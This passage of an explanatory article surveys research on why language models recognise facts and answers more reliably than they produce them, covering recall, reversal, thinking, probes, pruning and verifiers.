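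The definitions account for part of the contrast. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model that passed each question 90% of the time, independently of the others, would know only 66% of the facts. The opening of an article is also a strong hint, so some completions may be good guesses, although the researchers tried to leave out guessable answers. The strict definition can't explain the whole contrast, because GPT-5 failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded even on the direct questions alone.

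The encoding test measures whether a model can produce a fact when given a lot of help, so "encoded" doesn't mean the same as "recognised". It also tests behaviour, unlike attempts to read hidden knowledge from a model's internal states.

Rare facts are harder to recall than popular ones, even when a model has encoded them. GPT-5 had encoded 98.4% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 90.7% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 77.8% of the popular ones but only 52.9% of the rare ones. The three smallest Gemma models didn't show this pattern, because they had often failed to encode the rare facts. In the larger models, rare facts look like the invented facts partway through training, when a model had read them often enough to retain something but not to produce them reliably.

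### Why the direction of a question matters

Wikipedia's article on Oasis mentions the band before the Boardwalk club. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" follows the same order, so Calderon and colleagues call it a direct question. "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is a reverse question. Earlier research found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that give B and ask for A, a problem known as the reversal curse.

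The curse largely disappears when the model sees a list of options. These are GPT-5's results, without thinking, on the facts it had encoded:

| Question | Open answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: from Oasis to the Boardwalk | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Reverse: from the Boardwalk to Oasis | 74.0% | 90.7% |

Nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer. When they could choose from options, nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.

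Guessing could account for GPT-5's result on direct questions. A model that knew 83% of the answers and guessed at random among four options for the rest would score about 87%. On reverse questions, the same calculation gives about 81%, ten points below GPT-5's score. The comparison is rough because a model had to get both wordings of a question right in most of its answers. But it suggests that GPT-5's gap between recognising and recalling these facts was mainly on reverse questions.

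Calderon and colleagues take the result to mean that models have learned the association in both directions and struggle only to recall it in one of them. A one-way association could also produce this result. When a model learns to predict the next token in a sentence that starts with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk, it gets practice in going from the band to the club, but not from the club to the band. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can start from the band and use the association in the order it learned. A user who asks "Wasn't it Oasis?" also gives the model the band to start from.

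The options can also make reverse questions easier. One of the paper's sample questions asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. Friends Again is one of the four options, but the wording of the question rules it out. The direct version of the question doesn't rule out an option in this way.

### Does thinking help a model recall facts?

In the Wikipedia study, models designed to think before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall without thinking, compared with 5–15% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap between them from nine points to two.

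Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps models reach facts they have stored, because the questions don't require several steps of reasoning. Thinking also lets a model check candidates as it writes them down. Once it has written "Oasis", it can use the association in the order it learned it, which would explain why thinking helps so much with reverse questions.

Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks, from low to medium. Production changed by no more than a point in any of the six models. Balanced recognition accuracy changed by at most four points, but the verdicts changed more. GPT 5.4 mini mostly became more likely to accept figures, whether correct or altered. It accepted 91% of the correct ones, up from 71%, and rejected 43% of the altered ones, down from 54%.

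The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Calderon and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Mostly names, places, works and events from Wikipedia | Index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers |
| Thinking | Off, compared with the default setting | Low effort, compared with medium |
| Test of production | Eight answers to each of four questions | One answer to one question |
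| Leading models | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash | GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash |

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested Gemini 3 Flash. Thinking let it recall another 12.6% of the Wikipedia facts, but raising its effort left its production of prices, scores and lottery numbers at 62%.

The thinking settings are a more likely cause. Davidson and colleagues never switched thinking off, so they measured only the effect of additional thinking. If a little thinking brings most of the benefit, the models would already have had most of it at low effort.

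The kind of fact probably matters too. A model can work towards a band's name from its home town, members and songs. A lottery draw from 2005 has far fewer related details, and a model may never have stored the numbers at all. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking helped little with facts that a model hadn't encoded.

The strict test of knowledge may have made the benefit in the Wikipedia study look larger. If a model's chance of passing each question rose from 85% to 95%, and the results were independent, the share of facts for which it passed all four questions would rise from 52% to 81%. But this effect can only magnify an existing improvement. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test the same models on both sets of facts with thinking off, at low effort and at medium effort.

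### Exact wording

The gap can be very large when an answer has to be exact. *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested models on poems by Hafez and Saadi, two classical Persian poets whom Iranians often quote in conversation. The models received the first verse of a couplet and the poet's name, then either wrote the second verse, with only small errors allowed, or chose it from three candidates in the same metre. One wrong candidate came from the same poem, and the other came from a different poem but was close in meaning to the correct verse.

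GPT-5.2 completed 44.5% of Hafez's couplets and chose the right verse for 92.9%. For Saadi, it completed 2.6% and chose correctly for 85.5%. Guessing would get 33.3% of the choices right, and correcting for this leaves most of the gap between completing and choosing. Gemma 3 27B completed almost none of Hafez's couplets and chose correctly for 51.6%.

Some verse is easier to reproduce. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, it wrote the next line correctly 92.6% of the time. The most obvious explanation is that the sonnets appeared far more often in its training data, but that data isn't public and the poems also differ in other ways.

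A model can choose the right verse without remembering it, because that verse usually makes the best sense after the first. When the models chose wrongly, they tended to pick the verse from the same poem, which suggests they were going by theme or style. The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 a paraphrased explanation of each couplet by Hafez, which gave the meaning of the verse but not the poet's words. Its choices improved from 92.9% to 98.9% correct, but it still completed only 44.5% of the couplets.

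The training that turns a model into an assistant may make exact recall worse. The original version of the small model Gemma2-9B continued 20.6% of the Shakespeare lines correctly, compared with 4.6% for the version trained to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 8.3% to 2.0%. However, the two versions of each model received different prompts, which may explain part of the drop.

### Rare terms and obscure authors

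Even a single word can be hard to produce if a more common one is close in meaning. Hindi, for example, has separate words for a father's elder brother (*tau*) and younger brother (*chacha*), where English has only "uncle". Pardasani and Singh (2026) tested models on 25 family relationships in Hindi, Tamil and Korean in *Recognized but Not Produced*. They asked the models to write a birthday greeting or a wedding invitation to a relative and checked whether the right term appeared in the right script. They also asked two of the models to choose the term from four options.

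| Model | Correct term chosen | Correct term written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.9% | 24.2% |

Part of Llama's gap comes from script rather than vocabulary. It chose the right Korean term every time, but none of its 162 Korean messages contained Korean script, so none counted. Its gap was much smaller in Hindi (37 points) and Tamil (21 points).

GPT-OSS-120B always used the right script, so its errors are more informative. In Hindi, it was 90 points more accurate on paternal relatives than on the matching maternal ones. For example, it greeted a maternal grandmother with the word for a paternal one. The more familiar term may have outcompeted the correct one, much as a wrong band name can outcompete "Oasis".

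The options made the correct answer easier to guess. For a father's younger brother, the Hindi list contained two words for an uncle, *chacha* and *tau*, and the words for a nephew and a mother's sister. A model that could only rule out the last two would still guess right half the time. Pardasani and Singh describe the result as a difference between test formats, not as proof that the models had learned the words.

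The study of academic authorship by Zhong and colleagues shows how strongly a model's ability to produce a fact depends on how well known the fact is. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the same 9,108 papers they had asked GPT-4o about, and used citation counts as a rough measure of how often each paper appears in training data. For papers with at most two citations, over 98% of the names in the true and proposed lists combined were wrong or missing. For the most cited papers, this fell to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With each doubling of citations, the odds of an error fell by about a third. The prompt didn't allow the models to say they didn't know, so the error rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

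Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4o did well on multiple-choice questions about even the least cited papers, and concluded that its errors were mainly failures of retrieval. But when they searched two large open collections of training text, these papers hardly appeared, which makes that conclusion less certain. The searches were sensitive to small differences in formatting, and GPT-4o's own training data may have included more of the papers. If it didn't, the model can't have stored many of the author lists it picked out, and may have relied on a rough knowledge of who works with whom.

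## Is the missing answer still inside the model?

When a model names the wrong band, the right name may have ranked a close second or third in probability, but greedy decoding would never output it. Researchers have found many missing answers by looking at models' output probabilities and internal states, but they disagree about whether the internal states contain much that the output probabilities don't.

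### How the right answer can come third and never appear

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the first token of its answer about the Boardwalk club. The numbers are invented, and "Oasis" counts as a single token.

| Rank | First token | Probability | Where it probably leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.40 | The Stone Roses, or the Smiths |
| 2 | Joy | 0.22 | Joy Division |
| 3 | Oasis | 0.20 | Oasis |
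| 4 | Happy | 0.08 | Happy Mondays |

Greedy decoding writes "The". The model then runs again on text ending in "The", and "Oasis" now has almost no chance, because hardly anyone calls the band "The Oasis". If "Stone" gets 0.45 and "Smiths" 0.35, greedy decoding writes "Stone", then "Roses" at 0.99. It never changes the first token.

The whole answer "The Stone Roses" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.99, or about 0.18, which is lower than the 0.20 for "Oasis". Greedy decoding picked "The" first only because several band names begin with it, and so it produced the less probable answer.

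Sampling would produce "Oasis" about one time in five, so ten samples would have an 89% chance of including it at least once. Beam search is another option. It keeps several partial answers at each step and compares them later, so a search that kept three would still include "Oasis" after the first token.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested how much depends on the first token by giving 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and letting them write the rest greedily. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of errors, depending on the model. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when the model had ranked the right first token second to fifth, and under a third when the model had ranked it below the top thousand. Giving a random first token instead made every model less accurate.

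But a first token is also a hint. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore tested four of the models on questions where the right start wasn't among the model's leading candidates. They gave the model the right start and, separately, a wrong start that suited the same type of answer and had a similar probability. The models usually changed their answer to follow either one, but they continued the right start with more certainty in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models seem to have recognised some of the right starts, but much of the improvement may still have come from the information in the hint.

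A model that gets the first token of an answer right can still get the rest wrong. In another paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) adjusted the final internal state of eight small models to raise the score of the correct first token to a level typical of their successful answers. The models then wrote that token in 83–93% of the cases they had failed, but gave the full correct answer in only 31–38%. Many people's names begin with a token such as "John", so the model still has to produce the rest of the right name.

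### What happens when researchers remove half of a model's weights

Developers sometimes prune a finished model, removing some of its parameters, or weights, to make it cheaper to run. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used pruning to make a model fail questions it had answered correctly. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B without retraining it, and tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages.

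The test included only questions for which the intact model had both written the correct answer and chosen it from four options. After pruning, the model failed to write the answer but still chose the right option for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

One question asked when the Azores were discovered. The intact model wrote "Around 1427", while the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". The pruned model still chose the right date from the options, and it ranked the first token of "Around 1427" third most likely. Wen and colleagues count its written answer as an error, although it is just a less precise correct answer. Some of the other failures may also be correct but vague answers, because the grading checked whether the reply contained the expected words.

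Pruning mostly lowered the rank of the answers it affected without erasing them. Across all the questions where the pruned model could choose the right answer but no longer produce it, the median rank of the answer's first token was 3.5, out of a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. For questions the model had failed even before pruning, the median was 17.

Many of the demoted answers were easy to recover. On a subset of 900 questions, pruning cut greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Putting one worked example in the prompt reduced the accuracy lost to pruning from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have shown the model what sort of answer was needed, which would be enough to fix a reply like "the 15th century".

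Wen and colleagues also tested whether a list of candidates helps only when it contains the correct answer. The model had to write its answer each time.

| Candidates in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Three distractors | 42.2% |
| Four unrelated items | 32.1% |
| The correct answer and three distractors | 75.8% |

The paper doesn't say which version of the model these figures describe, but 46.9% is exactly the greedy score it reports for the intact Qwen3-8B, so they probably describe the intact model. Lists without the correct answer made the model less accurate, so the benefit didn't come from showing it what an answer should look like. Guessing can't explain all of the benefit either, because a model that knew 46.9% of the answers and guessed among four candidates for the rest would score only about 60%.

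Another possible explanation is that the model found the right answer by matching words in the passage included in each prompt. The distractors were correct answers to other questions, so the right answer may often have been the only candidate that appeared in the passage. Because the model had a passage to read, the experiment is also better evidence about reading and writing answers than about recalling facts from memory.

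### Are the errors of intact models near misses too?

The pruning results apply only partly to intact models. Wen and colleagues chose questions that the model could answer shortly before pruning, so unsurprisingly the answers still ranked near the top. An intact model, however, gets some questions wrong because it never learned the facts. Ten samples recovered the correct answer in about 31% of the pruned model's greedy failures but only about 20% of the intact model's.

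The effect also depends on model size. The same pattern appeared in pruned versions of Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini. But in the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning lowered scores on multiple-choice questions at least as much as on open-ended ones, which suggests that these models had lost the information altogether.

Sok and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their models were intact. They looked at the most probable first tokens that together held 95% of the probability. In about two-fifths of errors by Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, at least one of these tokens could lead to the correct answer. Demotion is therefore common in intact models, but by this measure it doesn't account for most of their errors.

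Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, studied near misses in four intact models. The questions covered 2,256 facts with 62 possible answers, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" (Argentina). An error counted as a near miss if the model chose the right answer at least three times out of four when it was given the same question with four options, in a different order each time. Near misses made up 60% of errors for Llama-3.1-8B, 54% for Qwen2.5-7B, 52% for Gemma-2-9B and 6% for Llama-3.2-1B.

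A model that guessed afresh each time would pass this test about 5% of the time, so the smallest model's result is close to pure guessing. Consistent guessing could also inflate the other figures, because a model that always prefers the same option, without knowing whether it is right, would pass a quarter of the time. The three larger models still did much better than that.

Rana also recorded the models' internal states just before they began to answer. For each layer and each possible answer, the study averaged the states from all the questions to which a model had given that answer. At a layer 47–71% of the way through the network, the states for questions given the same answer suddenly moved close to their shared average. In near misses, the average for the right answer was typically the nearest or second nearest to the question's state at this layer. In other errors, it typically ranked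 between fourth and eighth.

The model's output probabilities were as informative as its internal state. Rana measured how often each score would rank a random near miss above a random error of the other kind, where chance is 0.5. The internal state scored 0.75–0.82, and the right answer's rank in the output scored 0.77–0.82. The model's confidence in the answer it wrote scored only 0.49–0.66, so a hesitant reply is a poor sign that the right answer was close. The two better scores are less useful in practice because calculating them requires knowing the right answer.

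To check that these states affect the reply, Rana shifted them from their average for the wrong answer towards their average for the right one. Shifts late in the network made the models answer correctly in 83–97% of cases, compared with 2–4% for random shifts of the same size. But shifting a state towards a randomly chosen third answer usually produced that answer too, so the experiment shows that these states determine the reply, not that the model already knew the right answer.

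### Answers that don't appear in a thousand samples

Some answers rank so low that sampling practically never finds them, yet a model's internal states may still distinguish them from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They define knowledge through rankings. For each question, they form every possible pair of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and calculate

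K = (pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs)

K depends on how Gekhman and colleagues score the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes an answer, or that it calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier they trained to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge if K is significantly higher with the internal score than with any external one.

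They give the example of asking Gemma-2-9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
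| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When asked directly, the model was just as likely to accept BMW Group as it was to accept Volvo Buses. The probe ranked both correct answers first but scored every answer below 0.5, so it would have rejected them all if used as a simple test of right or wrong. Ranking answers correctly is therefore an easier standard to meet than recognising the correct ones.

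The main experiment covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap ranged from 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 48% for Mistral-7B to 14% for Llama-3-8B. In a smaller test, it was 12.5% for the larger Qwen3-32B.

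For every model and every type of question, the best external score was the probability of calling an answer correct, which beat the probability of writing the answer. This is evidence that the models recognise correct answers better than they produce them, and it doesn't depend on a probe.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model hadn't written it in any sample. In 7.2% of all questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

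Calderon and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind *Inside-Out*, suggest that a fact that seems reachable only with a probe may be one the model recalls in some contexts but not in others, so the right prompt could bring it out. *Inside-Out* used a single wording of each question and asked for the answer alone. A thousand samples thoroughly cover what the model writes in response to that one prompt, but they don't show what it would write after a different prompt or with time to think.

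Other experiments support this view. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and wrongly with another. They copied the model's internal state from the successful run into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. This made the correct first token the model's top prediction in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the copied state came from a question about a different fact. The prompt format had evidently determined whether the fact reached the later layers strongly enough to produce the right answer.

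Reasoning can help too. Sok and colleagues sampled 16 answers with reasoning for each question that Llama-3.1 had got wrong. At least one was correct for 59% of the 8B version's errors and 47% of the 70B version's, though some of these will have been lucky guesses. Nobody has yet tried new prompts and reasoning on the 9% of questions in *Inside-Out* where 1,000 samples failed, so we don't know whether either would help the model produce those answers.

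### Does a probe read the answer or learn it?

A probe may learn facts, or clues to the right answers, from its own training data, and could then succeed without revealing anything about what the model knows. Probes trained on multiple-choice tests are especially open to this objection. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes trained on the correct options were more accurate than the models themselves, and concludes that the models' internal states encode both the correct answer and the chosen one. But the small model that Chandak and colleagues trained could often find the right option without seeing the question, and a probe could learn the same shortcuts.

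To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and products in the test questions out of the probe's training data. They also trained classifiers on the text of the questions and answers alone. On a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, these classifiers scored 49–51%, no better than guessing, while the probe scored 64%. Memorised facts and telltale wording therefore can't explain the probe's success, although 64% is far from reliable.

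Such controls are essential because very simple features can be enough to identify a correct answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a correct answer from four samples on 34 of 39 questions. A selector that saw only superficial features, such as the answer's length and whether it was finished, succeeded on 35. Most groups of four contained an unusable answer, and avoiding it accounted for much of the success.

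A probe can also read how difficult a question looks. If a model usually gets questions about obscure people wrong, a probe can predict its errors by detecting that a name is obscure. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes to separate this kind of information, which other models also have, from anything private to the model, by comparing probes that read different models' states as they process the same question. If another model's states predict the first model's errors equally well, the probe has found nothing private. This objection is weaker against *Inside-Out*, which compares answers to the same question, so the difficulty is the same for all of them.

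The most serious challenge is that a probe may be unnecessary. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output scores. On tasks with exact right and wrong answers, the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid answers above invalid ones with an accuracy of 0.887–0.980, where 1 is perfect. A probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models ranked the answers well but had the wrong threshold for saying "yes". A wrong threshold can also cause acceptance bias, because a model can score the right answer higher than the wrong one and still say "yes" to both.

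This can't fully account for the results of *Inside-Out*. K depends only on the order of the scores, so moving the line between "yes" and "no" wouldn't change it, yet the probe still did better. But the tasks were different, and probes may help more with obscure facts about spouses and record labels than with problems that a model can check by following rules.

The probe in *Inside-Out* scores an answer that the model has already been given. Its success shows that the model's state then contains information for recognising the answer, but doesn't show that the answer was present when the model had only the question.

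Ruscio and Thompson tested the latter by examining each model's state at the end of the question, before it wrote anything. They checked whether the first token of the right answer scored higher than up to eight alternatives, taken from answers to similar questions. A trained probe found the right token in 27–31% of the models' failures. An identical probe trained on random labels found it in 10–15%, so the training method alone doesn't explain the result. Two other methods of reading the states, neither trained on correct answers, found it in 23–43%.

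But all three methods agreed on only 10–16% of the failures. They give similar estimates of how common such cases are, but don't reliably identify which failures qualify. Ruscio and Thompson tried to correct failures by raising the right token's score. Failures where one of these methods had found the token were no easier to correct than similar failures where the method hadn't found it. So even when researchers can find the right answer inside a model, the model may not have been about to write it.

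### Answers that need more work before the model can state them

In a worked problem, the model may have to compute the answer rather than retrieve it. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, tested how early in its reasoning a model can reach the right answer. They took complete solutions to 500 mathematics problems from MATH and cut each off after the first 10%. Then they either let the model continue freely eight times or added a phrase that forced it to state its final answer immediately.

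With thinking on, Qwen3-32B gave the correct forced answer to 34% of the problems. In 208 of the 500 problems (42%), the free continuations were mostly right but the forced answer was wrong. One problem asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. All eight free continuations gave the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. Another defined f(x) as 2 to the power of x and asked for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, which is the value of f(f(1)).

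Wang and Zhu's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that models know an answer before they can say it, because a model that continues freely also continues to calculate. When it stopped at 4, it may still have needed to apply f twice more and take the square root. Eight attempts from scratch were almost as accurate on these problems as continuations of the partial solutions, so the first tenth of the reasoning contributed little. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, attempts from scratch were 14–20 points less accurate, which suggests that the early reasoning had made real progress there.

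Wang and Zhu also found 29 problems that Qwen3-8B answered wrongly after its full reasoning, but correctly when they stopped it early and took the majority answer from short continuations. In all 29, the full reasoning had reached the correct answer and later replaced it with a wrong one.

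## Is checking a solution easier than finding one?

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, provided the solution contains something to check, as a full proof or a completed Sudoku grid does. A bare final answer often contains nothing to check, so a model may have to solve the problem again to judge it.

### Searching and checking

A person solves a Sudoku puzzle by filling the empty cells of a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, every column and every 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. A wrong digit may cause no visible conflict until twenty cells later, and then much of the work has to be undone. Checking a finished grid only requires looking at 27 groups of nine digits, in any order. Factoring a number such as 8,633 is similar, because one multiplication is enough to check the factors.

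Computer scientists study this difference in a general form called P versus NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in such a time. In late November 2026, nobody knew whether every problem in NP is also in P, but most computer scientists expected the answer to be no, according to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had published AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers have seen that problem as a "warmup" for the main one since the 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

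If P and NP differ, no training method can produce a model that quickly solves every large problem whose solutions it can quickly check. But P versus NP is about how the work grows as problems get larger, so we can't use it to predict whether a given model can solve a given puzzle. It also assumes that the checker follows a correct procedure, which a language model may fail to do.

Some solutions are easier to check than to find, but this doesn't help with isolated facts, because nothing in the word "Oasis" lets a model test whether the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Even in mathematics, some answers are hard to check. A computer can confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 500 kilometres by adding up the distances, but no known method can always quickly check a bare claim that the shortest possible route is 412 kilometres long.

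### Why a supplied proof helps

One of the problems in Wang and Zhu's experiment defined f(x) as 2 to the power of x and asked for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). A full solution has five lines:

f(1) = 2
f(2) = 4
f(4) = 16
f(16) = 65,536
√65,536 = 256

A model can check each line without working out the others. It also doesn't have to choose the next step, because the solution already gives it. This saves little work here, since the steps follow directly from the problem, but it can save much more when a step takes ingenuity. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to expected patterns in number theory, don't exist. Mathematicians soon shortened the proof to five pages. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find such a proof, but an expert can check this one in a few hours, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*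 (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

In a long proof, the check on each step has to be very reliable. Suppose a checker has a 2% chance of wrongly objecting to each correct step, independent of the other steps. It will object to at least one step in 64% of correct 50-step proofs.

Lean, a proof-checking program, avoids such slips by mechanically checking every step of a proof written in its formal language. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came with 73,000 lines of Lean code. But Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out, so a person still has to compare them. Similarly, every line of a solution to a word problem can be correct even if the solver misread the question.

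### Trained verifiers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used a trained checker to improve a model's answers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The researchers trained one GPT-3 family model to write solutions and a second, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. The verifier learned from 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled by whether the final answer was right. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With enough training data, this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

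Cobbe and colleagues argued that this worked partly because verification is generally simpler than generation. But their verifiers may not have checked solutions thoroughly. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, so the researchers suspected that the verifiers often relied on rough cues. Performance also started to fall with more than 400 solutions per problem. The researchers thought this was because a larger collection is more likely to include a wrong solution that fools the verifier.

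The verifier also learned from many labelled solutions, so its success doesn't show that the first model could recognise correct answers it failed to produce.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained each model to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws and describe the flaws, then compared these abilities within the same model. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. A program could grade four other tasks, including adding six-digit numbers and 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver makes each variable true or false to satisfy a list of conditions.

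| Ability | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Generation | Average quality of a single answer |
| Discrimination | Quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own judgement |
| Critique | Quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by how serious the model's valid criticisms of each were |

Choosing between only two answers limits how much good judgement can help. If a model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, both answers will be wrong 36% of the time, so even a perfect judge could reach only 64% accuracy.

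Models were better at judging answers than at producing them, unless they couldn't do the task at all. Their critiques were less useful than their judgements for summaries and 3-SAT, but more useful for addition and a reading test. The critiques had a slight advantage because a person or program threw out the invalid ones, so a model could guess at a flaw without much risk.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task, and warned that evaluating an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Judging a plan for solving climate change, for example, may require answering difficult economic questions, which may depend on climate predictions.

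### A formal definition of the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap as the improvement a solver gets from having its answers filtered. With f for the solver, g for the checker and J for average accuracy,

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering by g) − J(f's answers)

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question, four of them correct, and then accepts three of the correct answers and three of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 40% among all ten answers to 50% among the accepted ones, so the gap is 10 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. Accuracy could have risen by 60 points here, so the relative gap is 10/60, or about 17%.

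They tested base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant, and drew 128 answers to each question. These are some of the results for the Qwen-2 family, with each model checking its own answers:

| Parameters | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
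| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Song and colleagues had expected no gap on the trivia questions, which came from Natural Questions, because they thought a model either has learned a fact or hasn't. Davidson and colleagues' experiments with invented facts show that this view is too simple.

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy on the 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, from 8.8% to 25.8%, but didn't help the smaller models. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models couldn't reason well enough to check a grid, even with explicit instructions. Another possibility is that they wrote too few correct grids for a filter to find. A tester could separate the two explanations by showing each model equal numbers of correct and incorrect grids.

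On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap. With some checking methods, the relative gap grew steadily with training computation. When one model checked another's answers, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger solver narrowed it.

A gap can also close because models get better at producing answers. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models learn from answers they built up together. This reduced the average gap by 26–40%, and accuracy rose by 2.2–4.3 points. The models may have learned to produce some of the answers they could previously only recognise.

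### When the checker sees only a final answer

The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100 is −50. If a model sees only "−50", it can judge whether the sign and size are plausible, but to be sure it has to calculate the sum and compare the results. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, argue that a judge without a reference answer generally works like this, and turn the idea into a mathematical model. They make three assumptions:

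- The judge solves the question itself, independently of the candidate answer, and is right with probability c, which they call its competence.
- When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have reached any of the other k − 1 possible answers.
- The judge accepts the candidate if it matches its own answer and rejects it otherwise.

The judge therefore accepts a correct candidate with probability T = c. It accepts a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake, which happens with probability F = (1 − c) / (k − 1).

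Chen and colleagues measure performance by AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. A judge that only accepts or rejects gets the order right with probability T(1 − F) and ties with probability TF + (1 − T)(1 − F). Adding the first to half of the second gives

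AUC = (1 + T − F) / 2

which is the same as balanced recognition accuracy. Putting in the values of T and F gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

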